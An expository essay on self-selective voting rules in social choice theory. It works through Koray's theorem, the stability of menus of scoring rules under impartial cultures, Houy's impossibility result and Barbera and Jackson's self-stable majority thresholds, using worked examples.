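Borda fails against every rule in the family, even with only three voters. Suppose two of them rank the options a > b > c > d and the third ranks them b > c > d > a. Borda picks b, by 7 points to 6 for a. The lenient Condorcet rules in the family pick a because two thirds of the voters prefer it to each other option. Under the strict ones, no option qualifies, so they default to the first option on the list, and the example works against them only if that option is a. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so Borda picks the rival over itself.

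Plurality also fails against the whole family. The majoritarian compromise counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until some option has a majority. It chooses itself over all of these rivals when there are three voters, but fails against all of them when there are five or more.

Altuntaş turns these comparisons into a score, which is higher the more lenient a rival has to be before the rule rejects itself. The score separates rules that Koray's test treats alike, but it is also as high as possible for a rule that ignores almost everything the voters think. This is the rule with q so low that one voter is enough. An option then qualifies whenever nothing else is unanimously preferred to it, and the rule returns the first efficient option on the list.

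A society might go further and admit only rules that pick the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Koray and Slinko's theorem doesn't cover this standard, because the standard can exclude somebody's first choice. They suspect that self-selectivity suits Condorcet rules better than scoring rules, but leave open whether any Condorcet rule is self-selective. When the only rivals are Condorcet rules, the majority cycle from the previous section shows that none is self-selective for those 100 voters. A cycle has no Condorcet winner, so the permitted rules may pick any of the three options, and the earlier argument against every majority-based rule still applies.

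### Rules with more than one winner

So far every rule has had to return a single winner. Altuntaş reports an unpublished 1998 result by Koray on rules that may return several. It applies to rules that are neutral and "top-majoritarian" (which, judging by the name, means that an option ranked first by a majority must win). If such a rule is self-selective at profiles that have a Condorcet winner, it returns only Condorcet winners there.

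There can be more than one Condorcet winner if the number of voters is even and a tie counts as good enough. The Condorcet rule returns all of them, so it is the largest neutral rule that passes, and any other rule that passes returns only some of its winners. This matches the earlier result for preferences that rule out majority cycles. The result applies only where a Condorcet winner exists, so it does not resolve majority cycles.

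*Self-selection consistent functions* (Beviá and Barberà 2006) studies a different kind of multiple outcome, where society makes several decisions at once and each concerns only some of its members. A town might build two libraries that serve different residents, for example. The paper's condition requires the people whom a decision concerns to ratify it, so each library's users would have to confirm its location. Despite the similar name, the condition does not require a rule to choose itself. Like that requirement, however, it tests whether a decision made at one level still holds when the same society, or a part of it, considers the matter at another.

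### Preferences along a line

Restricting voters' preferences helps ordinary rules choose themselves more than excluding rival rules does. The standard restriction is to *single-peaked* preferences, where the options lie along a line and each voter has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they are from that point. This is plausible for a tax rate or a speed limit, but much less so for a choice among candidates who differ in many ways. Ünel (1999), in *Explorations of self-selective social choice functions*, showed that some rules other than dictatorships choose themselves when all preferences are single-peaked.

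Bhattacharya (2019), in *Constitutionally consistent voting rules over single-peaked domains*, identified all the unanimous and anonymous rules that pass a closely related test. A rule passes if it still produces the same outcome when the group applies it to a menu of rules that includes it. The rules that pass count voters by their favourite option, moving along the line from left to right, and choose the first option where the running total exceeds a threshold. The threshold can stay the same or fall from one option to the next, but it cannot rise. The mirror-image rules, which count from the right, also pass.

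Later work extends the idea from lines to trees, such as a road network without loops where a town must choose a site for a public facility. Bhattacharya (2023), in *Constitutionally consistent social choice functions on trees*, finds that a family of threshold rules remains consistent on trees. Consistency here means the independence condition from the proof of Koray's theorem. That condition leads to dictatorship when voters may have any preferences, but it is compatible with treating voters equally when their preferences are single-peaked.

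The original 100 voters have single-peaked preferences, with a on the left, b in the middle and c on the right. Forty of them like a best, 25 like b best and 35 like c best. The simplest threshold rules line up the voters' favourites from left to right and pick the one in position k. The median rule sets k to about 50 and picks b. When k is 1, the rule follows the most left-leaning voter, and when k is 100, it follows the most right-leaning one.

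All of these rules pass for every k, so the test can't distinguish the median from a rule that follows the most extreme voter. Any k up to 40 leads to a, any k from 41 to 65 leads to b, and any higher k leads to c, so the voters disagree about k just as they disagree about the options.

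## How often familiar rules choose themselves

Koray's theorem shows that plurality and Borda sometimes reject themselves, but a committee choosing between them would probably rather know how often this happens. That depends on which other rules are available and which preferences the voters are likely to have, so any calculation has to make assumptions about both.

The main published calculations test whether a menu of three scoring rules (plurality, Borda and antiplurality) is *stable* when there are three options. A menu is stable if, at every profile, at least one rule on it picks itself. This is much less demanding than Koray's test, because different rules can pass at different profiles and each rule is compared only with the others on the menu.

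With an odd number of voters, a menu of two of these rules is always stable. Both rules decide the meta-vote by majority, so the rule that leads to the majority's preferred option chooses itself. With three rules, stability is no longer guaranteed.

### Two ways to draw voters at random

Three options can be ranked in six ways. Under *impartial culture*, each voter independently draws one of the six rankings with equal probability. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, which Diss and colleagues trace to a 1976 paper by Gehrlein and Fishburn, every possible tally is equally likely. A tally records how many voters hold each ranking, but not which voters. With 41 voters and three options, there are 1,370,754 possible tallies.

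With 100 voters and two options, each voter's preference under impartial culture is like a fair coin toss, so the number who prefer the first option falls between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. Under impartial anonymous culture, every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so it falls in that range only about 21% of the time. Impartial anonymous culture therefore produces many landslides, while impartial culture produces mostly close elections. In a very large electorate, almost every two-way vote under impartial culture splits nearly evenly.

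### Forty-one voters and three ways to treat a tie

Before they could calculate anything, Diss and colleagues had to decide what happens when two rules lead to the same option. They give an example with 41 voters:

| Voters | Ranking of options |
|---|---|
| 10 | a > b > c |
| 10 | a > c > b |
| 10 | c > a > b |
| 8 | c > b > a |
| 3 | b > c > a |

Plurality picks a, with 20 first places to 18 for c and 3 for b. Borda also picks a, by 50 points to 49 for c and 24 for b. Antiplurality picks c, which has 31 points to 30 for a and 21 for b. (The working paper prints b as the antiplurality winner, but the split between voters that it goes on to use is only correct for c.)

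In the meta-vote, the 21 voters who prefer c to a want antiplurality. The other 20 want plurality or Borda and don't mind which.

Under the first convention that Diss and colleagues consider, each voter gives one point to every rule in the group they prefer and none to the rest. Antiplurality then gets 21 points, and plurality and Borda get 20 each, whichever of the three rules the voters use for the count. All three rules therefore choose antiplurality, so it is the only one that chooses itself.

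The second convention averages the points. For example, two rules that tie for second and third place on a Borda ballot split 1 point, so each gets half a point. Under plurality, antiplurality then wins with 21 points to 10 each for the others. Under Borda, it wins with 42 points to 40.5 each. But under antiplurality, it loses with 21 points to 30.5 each for plurality and Borda. No rule chooses itself, so the menu is not stable.

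Under Koray's more generous convention, a rule chooses itself if it wins under at least one way of ordering the tied rules. If all 41 voters rank Borda just ahead of plurality, Borda gets 61 points, antiplurality 42 and plurality 20, so Borda chooses itself. Averaging had given Borda and plurality 40.5 points each.

No ordering makes either of the other two rules choose itself. Plurality can get at most 20 first places, while antiplurality gets 21. Antiplurality has 20 last places, and plurality and Borda share the remaining 21, so one of them always has 10 or fewer, which is fewer than antiplurality has.

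| Treatment of ties | Rules that pick themselves | Option they lead to |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each rule in the preferred group | Antiplurality | c |
| Averaged points | None | None |
| Koray's most favourable ordering | Borda | a |

The voters, options and menu are the same in every row, so the tie convention alone determines whether any rule passes. It can also determine which option the passing rule selects.

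The first convention is the hardest to defend, because it replaces all three rules with a majority vote between two groups. Antiplurality normally gives a point to every option except a voter's last choice, so a committee that used it would have to ask each of the 21 voters whether plurality or Borda comes last. Averaging is more natural, since it gives each rule the score it would get on average if voters ordered tied rules by tossing a coin.

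### Results for the menu of three

Diss and colleagues calculated how often the menu is stable under impartial anonymous culture as the number of voters grows without limit, when ties between options become rare enough to ignore. They sorted the cases by which rules lead to the same option.

If plurality and antiplurality pick the same option, Borda must pick it too, because an option's Borda score is the sum of its plurality and antiplurality scores. That leaves four possible patterns of agreement among the three rules. The last column uses averaged points, and a rule counts as picking itself there if it ties for first place with another rule that leads to the same option, as it does for Diss and colleagues.

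| Rules that agree | Share of cases | Rules that pick themselves |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 52.3% | All three |
| Plurality and Borda | 30.1% | Borda if a majority prefers its option to antiplurality's; plurality too if two thirds do |
| Borda and antiplurality | 16.4% | Plurality and antiplurality always; Borda if a majority prefers its option to plurality's |
| None | 1.2% | All three |

Under the first convention, the menu is stable in every case. If the rules lead to only two options, a majority prefers one of them, and any rule that leads to it picks itself. Under averaging, the menu is stable in 98.17% of cases. It is unstable only when plurality and Borda agree and a majority prefers the option that antiplurality picks, as with the 41 voters.

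Plurality does well in a meta-vote counted by plurality when the other two rules agree on a different winner, because those two rules split their supporters' first places. Plurality's winner must have more than a third of the first places on the original ballots, so more than a third of the voters prefer plurality. Each of the other rules then gets less than a third of the first places in the meta-vote.

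Antiplurality does badly when it disagrees with the other two rules, because its opponents all rank it last, while its supporters split their last places between the other two. To pick itself, it would need the support of more than two thirds of the voters, which is impossible if Borda disagrees with it. Suppose Borda picks a and antiplurality picks b. A voter who prefers a to b adds at most 2 points to a's lead over b under Borda, and a voter who prefers b subtracts at least 1. So a can lead only if more than a third of the voters prefer it to b.

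To get the percentages, Diss and colleagues had to count tallies. A tally is a list of six whole numbers that add up to the number of voters, n. A condition such as "a beats b under Borda" is a linear inequality in those numbers, and the tallies that meet several such conditions are the lattice points (points with whole-number coordinates) inside a many-sided solid. In the 1960s Eugène Ehrhart showed that as such a solid expands with n, the number of lattice points in it is given by a polynomial in n whose coefficients may vary periodically.

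In a large electorate, only the leading term of each count matters. The number of tallies where plurality and Borda pick a, antiplurality picks b and a majority prefers b to a has the leading term (79/3,110,400)n⁵. The number of all tallies has the leading term n⁵/120, so these cases make up about 0.305% of the total. Two of the three options can be assigned to the roles of a and b in six ways, which gives the 1.83% of cases where the menu is unstable.

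The 98.17% figure is high partly because all three rules agree in more than half the cases. Among the cases where at least two rules disagree, the menu is unstable about 3.8% of the time.

### How often each rule passes

The working paper reports how often at least one rule chooses itself, but its conditions and percentages also show how often each rule does. Under averaging, antiplurality chooses itself in 69.9% of cases, all except those where plurality and Borda agree against it. Borda chooses itself in at least 81.8% of cases and plurality in at least 69.9%.

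Koray's convention leaves antiplurality at 69.9% but raises plurality to 98.2%. Under it, Borda always picks itself from this menu. If another rule leads to the same option, Borda gains from being ranked just ahead of it. Borda then needs the support of only a third of the voters to beat the remaining rule, and the calculation above showed that it always has that much.

Borda's perfect record is less impressive than it looks. In 17.6% of all cases, and more than a third of those in which the rules disagree, either all three rules disagree or plurality disagrees with the other two. Plurality and antiplurality then each pick themselves but lead to different options, so the group still has not settled how to decide.

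### Other menus and other voters

How often Borda chooses itself also depends on whether antiplurality is among the available rules. When only plurality and Borda are available, they lead to different options in the same 17.6% of cases. Both rules reduce to majority voting when there are only two alternatives, so in those cases one rule chooses itself and the other also chooses that rule.

Replacing antiplurality with runoff also hurts Borda. Suppose three voters rank the options a > b > c and two rank them b > c > a. Plurality and runoff pick a, while Borda picks b by 7 points to 6. In the meta-vote, Borda gets 4 points from its two supporters and none from the other three. Plurality and runoff share the remaining 11 points, so at least one of them must beat Borda, however the voters rank those two rules.

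The menu of plurality, runoff and Borda is nevertheless stable under Koray's convention when there are three options and an odd number of voters, again ignoring ties between the options. If the rules lead to three different options, they all pick themselves. If they lead to two, a majority prefers one of those options to the other. If plurality or runoff leads to the preferred option, that rule picks itself, because everyone in the majority can rank it first. If only Borda leads to the preferred option, Borda picks itself when the other two rules' points are divided evenly between them. Antiplurality has no such guarantee, because it can fail to pick itself even when a majority ranks it first.

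Diss and colleagues leave menus with runoff or the Copeland rule as open questions, and ask whether adding more scoring rules would eventually make a menu stable. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many two-way majority votes they win, so it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. When there is one, Copeland also picks itself under Koray's convention, as the Condorcet rule does, however many neutral rules are on the menu. It is a standard result that under impartial anonymous culture with three options, a large electorate has a Condorcet winner in 15 cases out of 16. Copeland therefore picks itself at least 93.75% of the time on every such menu, though Borda's figure on its best menu is higher.

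*On the stability of a triplet of scoring rules* (Diss and Merlin, 2010) derives a probability of stability for plurality, Borda and antiplurality under impartial culture. This probability isn't directly comparable with the 98.17%, because Diss and Merlin reject the assumption that voters judge rules only by their results. In their setting, a voter can prefer Borda to plurality even when both lead to the same option.

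The choice of model matters even if voters do judge by results. With averaging, plurality picks itself alongside Borda only if two thirds of the voters favour plurality's option over antiplurality's. Under impartial culture, two-way votes in a large electorate are almost evenly split, so plurality would reject itself nearly every time antiplurality alone chose a different option.

*An example of probability computations under the IAC assumption* (Diss, Louichi and colleagues, 2012), the journal version of the working paper, compares voters who judge rules by their results with voters who don't. This matters because agreement among all three rules, which occurs in 52.3% of cases, is harmless only if voters don't care which rule produces the result.

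### Lying to a rule that chooses itself

All these calculations assume that voters rank the options honestly. But a coalition can sometimes *manipulate* an election, meaning that its members get a result they prefer by lying about their rankings. In large electorates, the chance that some coalition can do this is about one half under Borda, 7/24 (29%) under plurality and 3/16 (19%) under Copeland, according to *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances*.

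Diss (2013), in *Strategic manipulability of self-selective social choice rules*, recalculated the probability that these three rules can be manipulated when they must also be self-selective. With three options, this probability fell sharply for both individuals and coalitions. Borda was still more vulnerable to coalitions than plurality or Copeland. Plurality seemed more vulnerable to individuals once the number of voters passed a threshold.

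This fits Koray's theorem, which implies that a neutral and unanimous rule that always picks itself can't be manipulated. But a rule that picks itself at one profile can still be open to manipulation there. Plurality picks itself in the original example with 100 voters, yet the 25 who like b best could elect c instead of a by voting for c.

Manipulation also makes it harder for voters to judge the rules. A voter may support Borda because it would elect candidate a if everyone voted honestly, then find, once Borda is in force, that a coalition can get c elected instead.

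### Why real electorates may differ

Impartial models are useful for comparing rules because they don't favour any option in advance, but this also makes them poor forecasts of real elections. Real voters follow parties, read the same news and often agree about which candidates are similar, so some rankings are common and others hardly occur. *In Silico Voting Experiments* (Laslier, 2010) describes impartial cultures as standard in social choice theory, whereas political scientists often use spatial models, in which voters and candidates have positions and voters prefer candidates closer to them. Spatial models fit ranking data from real elections much better than impartial models do.

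If preferences are single-peaked with b in the middle, the menu of plurality, Borda and antiplurality is always stable, even with averaged points, so the 1.83% failure rate drops to zero. Nobody ranks b last, so antiplurality picks b. Everyone who doesn't rank a first prefers b to a, so Borda can pick a over b only if a majority ranks a first. That majority prefers a to b, so Borda picks itself. The same reasoning applies to c.

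Failures may be more common in other electorates. In the unstable example with 41 voters, two strong candidates are almost level, with 20 and 18 first places, and a weak third has 3. Many real elections look like this, but impartial anonymous culture treats such a tally as no more likely than any other. In such a close contest, a single ballot can also change whether a rule picks itself. If one of the ten voters who rank the options c > a > b changed to a > c > b, each rule would still lead to the same option as before, but a majority would now prefer a to c, and Borda would pick itself.

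## Voters who judge rules by principle

In the example with three voters and five options, Borda rejects itself because voter 2 prefers the dictatorship of voter 1, which leads to a, whereas Borda leads to b. But if voter 2 thinks nobody should be a dictator, and would rather accept b than be ruled by voter 1, Borda beats the dictatorship by two votes to one and picks itself, even though nobody's preferences among the options have changed.

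Koray's model cannot account for this objection, because it derives each voter's ranking of the rules from her ranking of the options. *On the stability of procedures and constitutions in social choice theory* (2005), a thesis, questions this step, since many citizens value democratic principles for their own sake and reject the very idea of dictatorship. The thesis therefore goes to the opposite extreme and assumes no connection between voters' views of the options and their views of the rules. For example, a voter may strongly prefer option a but rank the only rule that leads to it last.

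Houy (2004), in *A note on the impossibility of a set of constitutions*, studies which sets of voting rules would be stable. Koray and Slinko describe Houy's voters as judging rules only by their intrinsic value, ignoring the immediate consequences. We call such a ranking of rules *free*.

### Two people who would rather not rule

Strictly speaking, no voting rule can pick itself. A rule is a function that takes rankings and returns an option, and a function can't be one of its own outputs. The thesis avoids this problem by defining a constitution as a sequence of rules, one for each level. "Plurality picks plurality" then means that plurality at the second level picks plurality at the first. Koray and Slinko avoid the same problem by defining rules over numbered ballot positions, which can stand for candidates or rules.

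The thesis gives an example of what can go wrong when voters can rank rules in any order. Person 1 wants person 2 to be dictator, and person 2 wants person 1 to be dictator. If person 1 decides, she hands power to person 2, who hands it back, so neither would choose their own dictatorship.

There are four possible cases with two people and these two dictatorships:

| Person 1 wants | Person 2 wants | Dictatorships that pick themselves |
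|---|---|---|
| Person 1 to rule | Person 2 to rule | Both |
| Person 1 to rule | Person 1 to rule | Person 1's |
| Person 2 to rule | Person 2 to rule | Person 2's |
| Person 2 to rule | Person 1 to rule | Neither |

If the two people cared only about results and had different favourite options, only the case in the top row could occur, because each would get her favourite by ruling and something worse by letting the other rule. Free rankings also allow the other three cases.

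### Houy's impossibility result

Houy asks whether there is a menu of different neutral rules in which exactly one rule picks itself, whatever the voters think of the rules. A group that agreed on such a menu would always know which rule to use, but Houy proves that none exists.

His result also covers rules that can return several winners, but the difficulty is easiest to see with single winners. In the original example with 100 voters, plurality picks a, Borda picks b and runoff picks c. Now suppose these voters rank the three rules instead, in the same pattern, with a different rule replacing each option. Voters can rank the rules in any way, so any rule can replace any option. Plurality then picks the rule that replaces a, Borda the one that replaces b, and runoff the one that replaces c.

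| In place of a (plurality's pick) | In place of b (Borda's pick) | In place of c (runoff's pick) | Rules that pick themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Borda | Runoff | All three |
| Plurality | Runoff | Borda | Plurality |
| Borda | Plurality | Runoff | Runoff |
| Runoff | Borda | Plurality | Borda |
| Borda | Runoff | Plurality | None |
| Runoff | Plurality | Borda | None |

Voters who care only about results must have the rankings in the top row. If voters can rank the rules in any order, any row is possible. In the fifth row, for example, 40 voters rank the rules Borda > runoff > plurality, 35 rank them plurality > runoff > Borda, and 25 rank them runoff > plurality > Borda. Plurality picks Borda, with 40 first places. Borda picks runoff, which gets 125 points to 95 for plurality and 80 for Borda. Runoff picks plurality, by 60 votes to 40 in the second round, which completes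 a cycle.

Across the six rows, the number of rules that pick themselves averages exactly one. The same average holds for any menu of k neutral rules and any profile with k options. Each rule picks one option, and it picks itself only if that option is given its name. This happens in 1/k of the ways to assign the rules' names to the options, so the average number of rules that pick themselves is k × 1/k = 1.

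If all the rules pick the same option at that profile, exactly one rule picks itself under every assignment. If two rules pick different options, some assignment gives each of those options the name of the rule that picks it, so at least two rules pick themselves. Since the average over all assignments is one, there must be another assignment under which no rule picks itself. The condition therefore fails if two rules on the menu disagree about even one ballot with as many options as the menu has rules.

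Plurality and Borda always pick the same winner when there are only two options. If they are the only two rules on the menu and the number of voters is odd, exactly one of them picks itself, even if voters can rank the rules in any order. With a third rule on the menu, plurality and Borda can pick different winners.

Diss and Merlin use a weaker test, which requires only that at least one rule be self-selective. The argument about averages shows that single-winner rules which disagree fail this test too. With three rules, any disagreement leaves two of the six assignments without a self-selective rule. In a large electorate where every tally of rankings of the rules is equally likely, plurality, Borda and antiplurality disagree in 47.7% of cases, so about 16% of cases have no self-selective rule. The highest figure in the previous section, for voters who cared only about results, was 1.83%.

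Houy also finds that a menu of rules can meet a weaker stability condition, but this helps only until stability is extended to higher levels, where the group also chooses the rules for choosing rules. The group then still faces many reasonable rules, and social choice theory has no agreed way of choosing between them.

### What happens to Koray's proof

The proof of Koray's theorem derives independence of irrelevant alternatives by treating voters' rankings of the rules as their rankings of the options under new names. This requires voters to rank rules by the options those rules select, so the proof doesn't apply when voters can rank rules freely.

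When voters can rank rules freely, their ranking of a rule F need not depend on the option x that F leads to. They could all like x best and all rank F last. F's choice from the menu therefore doesn't show what F would choose from a shorter list of options, so the proof fails at its first step.

This does not help Borda and plurality meet Koray's requirement that a rule pick itself at every profile. Suppose a neutral rule picks itself over a single rival. If every voter swaps the two names on her ballot, the rule must pick the rival instead. So no neutral rule can always pick itself when voters may rank the rules in any order.

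Dictatorship, like the other rules, fails to choose itself. If the dictator can object to her own power, she may prefer Borda, and dictatorship then selects Borda.

Free rankings therefore remove dictatorship's special status without giving it to any other rule. They are also too permissive to describe people well. Most principles concern properties of rules, such as treating voters alike, and this limits the rankings that make sense. With 100 voters there are 100 possible dictatorships, and someone who objects to dictatorship because it treats voters unequally should object to all of them. A free ranking could put 50 of these dictatorships above Borda and 50 below it for no reason.

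### What people's choices can reveal

Real votes on voting rules rarely show whether voters are guided more by self-interest or by principle, because both often favor the same rule. Before the British referendum of 2011, the Liberal Democrats had argued for decades that first-past-the-post was unfair, but they also stood to gain seats from a change. A supporter who wanted more seats for the party and one who wanted a fairer system would have voted the same way.

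An experimenter can separate some of these motives by controlling when people learn what they stand to gain. Suppose five people will vote on a project from which each will either gain $6 or lose $2. The group gains overall if at least two people gain, since two gains and three losses total $6, while one gain and four losses total –$2. A rule that passes the project with two votes therefore gives the group the most money.

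If everyone faces the same chances, even a selfish person should want the two-vote rule before she knows her own position, because it also gives her the best average payoff. Choosing it at this stage is therefore not evidence of generosity. Once she knows that she will lose $2, a selfish person should want to require unanimity so that she can block the project. If she still supports the two-vote rule, she must have a reason other than her own payoff.

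*Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms* (Engelmann and Grüner, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects with private information about their own stakes chose a voting rule and then voted under it. Concern for the group's total payoff was important in their choice of rule, but selfish behaviour seemed to dominate the vote. In a setting with asymmetric stakes, groups that could choose their rule did better than groups that had to use simple majority.

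This is evidence against the idea that people choose rules only to serve themselves, but it isn't much evidence for Houy's picture. A subject who chooses a rule because it raises the group's total payoff is still judging it by its results, and would presumably drop it if the payoffs changed. Her selfish vote in the second stage may be consistent with this, because a rule that uses votes to measure who gains works best if people vote according to their own gains and losses.

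Koray's model can allow for some concern for others, since it makes no assumption about why a voter ranks the options as she does. But it can't allow for a strict preference between two rules that lead to the same option. To test for principle more directly, an experimenter could offer people a choice between a majority vote and one person's decision, tell them that both would lead to the same result, and see whether they consistently prefer the vote. The amount they would pay to get the vote would then show how strongly they held the principle.

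Self-interest explains part of what people do, and uncertainty about their own position can make selfish people choose as if they were fair. In the experiment, people also showed a concern for the group that neither self-interest nor uncertainty explains. The experiment does not show how often people would keep a rule on principle when everyone would do better under another.

### Combining results and principles

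Koray and Slinko expect that a future approach might consider both immediate consequences and ethical objections. The simplest version would put principle first. For example, voters might rank every dictatorship below every other rule and otherwise judge rules by their results.

A principle that only excludes dictatorships would keep Borda from losing to the dictatorship in the three-voter example, but it wouldn't keep Borda and plurality from losing to each other, because both rules treat voters alike. In the example with 100 voters, plurality still picks Borda when those are the only two rules available, because 60 voters prefer b to a and object to neither rule. In the example from *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* where three of five voters prefer plurality's option, Borda still picks plurality.

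More demanding principles could settle the choice of rule, but voters may not share them. One voter may want the rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, while another thinks that first choices should count most. If voters disagree enough, one majority can prefer plurality to Borda, another Borda to runoff, and a third runoff to plurality, which is the same kind of cycle that can arise when voters judge rules by their results.

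Putting principle first is also unrealistic if the stakes are high enough. Voter 2 may give up a for b to avoid a dictatorship when the difference between the two options is worth $10 to her, but accept the dictatorship when it is worth $10,000. Her ranking of the options and her opinion of dictatorship are the same in both cases. A combined model must therefore include how strongly she feels about the options and about dictatorship, whereas the profiles in Koray's theory contain only her ranking of the options.

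Karni and Safra's *Individual Sense of Justice* (2002), which *A note on the impossibility of a set of constitutions* cites, offers one way to add this information. In their model, a person choosing between random procedures for allocating goods has one utility function for her self-interest and another for her moral judgment. Under a further condition, her overall preference depends on the sum of the two.

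Applying this to voting rules would still leave open how voters judge the rules for choosing rules. If voters care only about results, their rankings of the options determine how they rank rules, rules for choosing rules, and so on. But a principle that a voter holds at one level may not apply at the next. She may favour majority voting for ordinary laws and unanimity for constitutional changes, so the model would have to specify her principles separately for each level.

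## Which majority threshold a society would keep

Voters can disagree about a rule even before they know which proposals it will govern. In a club drafting its bylaws, a member who expects to like most new proposals will want them to pass easily, while one who is happy with the club as it is will want them to be hard to pass.

Barbera and Jackson build their theory on such expectations. They consider only decisions between a status quo and one proposed change, and only rules under which the change passes if at least s of the n voters support it. With ten voters, s = 1 lets any single voter pass a change, s = 6 is simple majority and s = 10 is unanimity. If a society uses the threshold s for all its decisions, including decisions about s itself, then s is self-stable when there is no other threshold that s or more voters prefer to it.

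### A voter's chance of getting her way

Voter i will favour a future change with probability p_i, and each voter's view is independent of the others'. She gets a utility of 1 if the decision goes her way and 0 if it doesn't, so her expected utility is just her chance of getting her way:

U_i(s) = p_i × Pr(at least s − 1 of the others want the change) + (1 − p_i) × Pr(at most s − 1 of the others want the change)

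The first term covers the case where she wants the change. Her own vote counts towards the threshold, so she needs only s − 1 others to agree. The second term covers the case where she opposes the change, and she wins if fewer than s others support it.

Suppose the society raises its threshold from k to k + 1. This matters only when exactly k people want a change, which then fails instead of passing. Voter i gains if she opposes the change and loses if she is one of its k supporters. She therefore prefers to keep the threshold at k if she is probably one of the supporters when exactly k people want a change.

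The more supporters there are, the more likely she is to be among them, so her answer switches from no to yes at some point as k rises. Her favourite threshold, or *peak*, is the smallest k for which the answer is yes. Below her peak she always wants to raise the threshold, and above it she always wants to lower it. Her preferences over thresholds are therefore single-peaked, as Badger proved in 1972. (If her chance of being a supporter is exactly one half for some k, she has two adjacent peaks.)

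Voters who are more likely to favour change prefer lower thresholds. Suppose voters i and j favour change with probabilities p_i and p_j, where p_j is larger. When both support a proposal, or both oppose it, a higher threshold helps or hurts them equally. Their interests differ only when exactly one of them supports it, and that one is more likely to be j. Barbera and Jackson calculate that raising the threshold from k to k + 1 is better for i than for j by 2(p_j − p_i) times the probability that exactly k − 1 of the remaining voters want the change. So if two voters agree on which of two thresholds is better, everyone whose probability of favouring change lies between theirs agrees too.

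### Why conservative voters don't want a high threshold

Barbera and Jackson's first theorem shows that if every member of a society has only a 1% chance of favouring any given change, they all still want simple majority rather than a high threshold.

If all voters are alike and k of the n want a change, each voter has a k/n chance of being one of the k. A voter is therefore probably a supporter exactly when more than half of the voters are. With an odd number of voters, this makes simple majority everyone's favourite threshold and the only self-stable one. With an even number, a threshold of exactly half is just as good, and both are self-stable. The 1% does not affect this. A conservative voter knows that she will probably oppose the next proposal, but everyone else probably will too, and if 51 out of 100 such voters support something, she is probably one of them.

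Simple majority also maximizes the voters' total expected utility, whether or not they are alike. Rae conjectured this in 1969, while trying to justify majority rule by how often an individual could expect to get her way. Badger and Curtis proved it in 1972, and Barbera and Jackson give a much shorter proof. On any proposal, the number of voters who get their way is largest when the larger side wins. Under simple majority the larger side always wins, so no other threshold can do better on average.

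Any other threshold that is better for some voters must therefore be worse for others. The voter readiest for change never has an ideal threshold above simple majority, and the voter most reluctant to change never has one below it.

An earlier version of the paper adds an argument about trading votes. Under any threshold that sometimes lets the smaller side win, all the voters could agree that the smaller side will vote with the larger on some of those occasions, chosen at random. Barbera and Jackson show that such an agreement can benefit everyone, because each voter is more often on the larger side than the smaller one. Under simple majority, no such agreement can benefit everyone (the same is true of a threshold of exactly half when n is even). But if there are at least four voters, then under any threshold some subset of them can gain by trading votes among themselves.

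These are good reasons for a voter to choose simple majority before she knows her own probability. But once voters know their probabilities, some may prefer another threshold and have enough votes to adopt it.

### Ten voters who would abandon simple majority

In Barbera and Jackson's first example, four of ten voters each have a 1% chance of favouring a change, and the other six each have a 99% chance.

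If only three people want a change, they almost certainly all come from the group of six, so a member of that group has just under a one-half chance of being one of them. If four people want it, her chance is about two thirds, so her peak is 4. For a member of the group of four, seven supporters would probably mean all of the six and one of her own group, which gives her only about a one-in-four chance of being a supporter. With eight supporters, her chance is slightly more than half, so her peak is 8.

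The formula gives these chances of getting one's way:

| Threshold | Each of the four reluctant voters | Each of the six others |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 6.6% | 95.3% |
| 7 | 97.2% | 4.7% |
| 8 | 99.0% | 1.1% |

Only thresholds of 7 and 8 are self-stable. The six would like to lower either one but don't have enough votes. At 5 or 6, they have enough to move the threshold down to 4, and at 4 the reluctant voters have just enough to raise it again. Thresholds below 4 or above 8 are not self-stable either, because everyone prefers 4 to anything lower and 8 to anything higher.

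Self-stability is not evidence that a threshold is good for the society. A threshold of 7 lasts and simple majority doesn't, even though about six of the ten voters can expect to get their way on any proposal under simple majority and only about four can at 7.

The definition also assumes that voters don't look ahead. Suppose the society starts with simple majority and the six lower the threshold to 4, which raises their chances from 95% to 99%. The four reluctant voters now have enough votes to raise the threshold to 8, where the six get their way about 1% of the time and lack the votes to change the threshold again. If the six had foreseen this, they would have stopped at 5, where their chances are within a tenth of a percentage point of those at 4 and four voters can't change the threshold. Barbera and Jackson say that they don't model how a society reaches a self-stable threshold. In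 this example, a society of farsighted voters might never reach one.

### Five voters who would keep no threshold

Some societies have no self-stable threshold at all. In Barbera and Jackson's second example, voters 1, 2 and 3 each have a probability of 1/2 of favouring change, voter 4 has 3/8 and voter 5 has 3/16. Their chances of getting their way are:

| Threshold | Each of voters 1–3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
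|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 25.1% |
| 2 | **68.0%** | 60.5% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 67.8% | **71.7%** | 71.7% |
| 4 | 57.0% | 68.4% | **82.4%** |
| 5 | 50.9% | 63.4% | 82.1% |

The peaks, in bold, are 2 for the first three voters, 3 for voter 4 and 4 for voter 5. Everyone would raise the threshold from 1 and lower it from 5. At 4, voters 1 to 4 have the four votes they need to lower it to 3. At 3, voters 1, 2 and 3 have the three votes they need to lower it to 2. But at 2, voters 4 and 5 have the two votes they need to raise it back to 3. (The paper's text names voters 3 and 4 here, but voter 3 is happy with 2.)

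Single-peaked preferences usually prevent cycles. If these voters always chose between thresholds by simple majority, they would settle on 2, the median of their peaks. They cycle because the threshold in force also sets the number of votes needed to change it, so a threshold of 2 can be changed by only two votes.

Moving from 3 to 2 improves the first three voters' chances by only a fifth of a percentage point each, while it lowers voter 4's by about 11 points and voter 5's by about 25. Each vote counts the same, however much the voter stands to gain or lose. If the five could bargain, voters 4 and 5 could easily offer the others enough to keep the threshold at 3, so a society that has this problem in theory might not have it in practice.

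### When a self-stable threshold exists

Barbera and Jackson's second theorem identifies several cases where a society is sure to have a self-stable threshold. In one, the median of the voters' peaks is at or above simple majority. If the threshold is set at that median, at most half of the voters want to lower it and at most half want to raise it, so neither group is large enough to change it.

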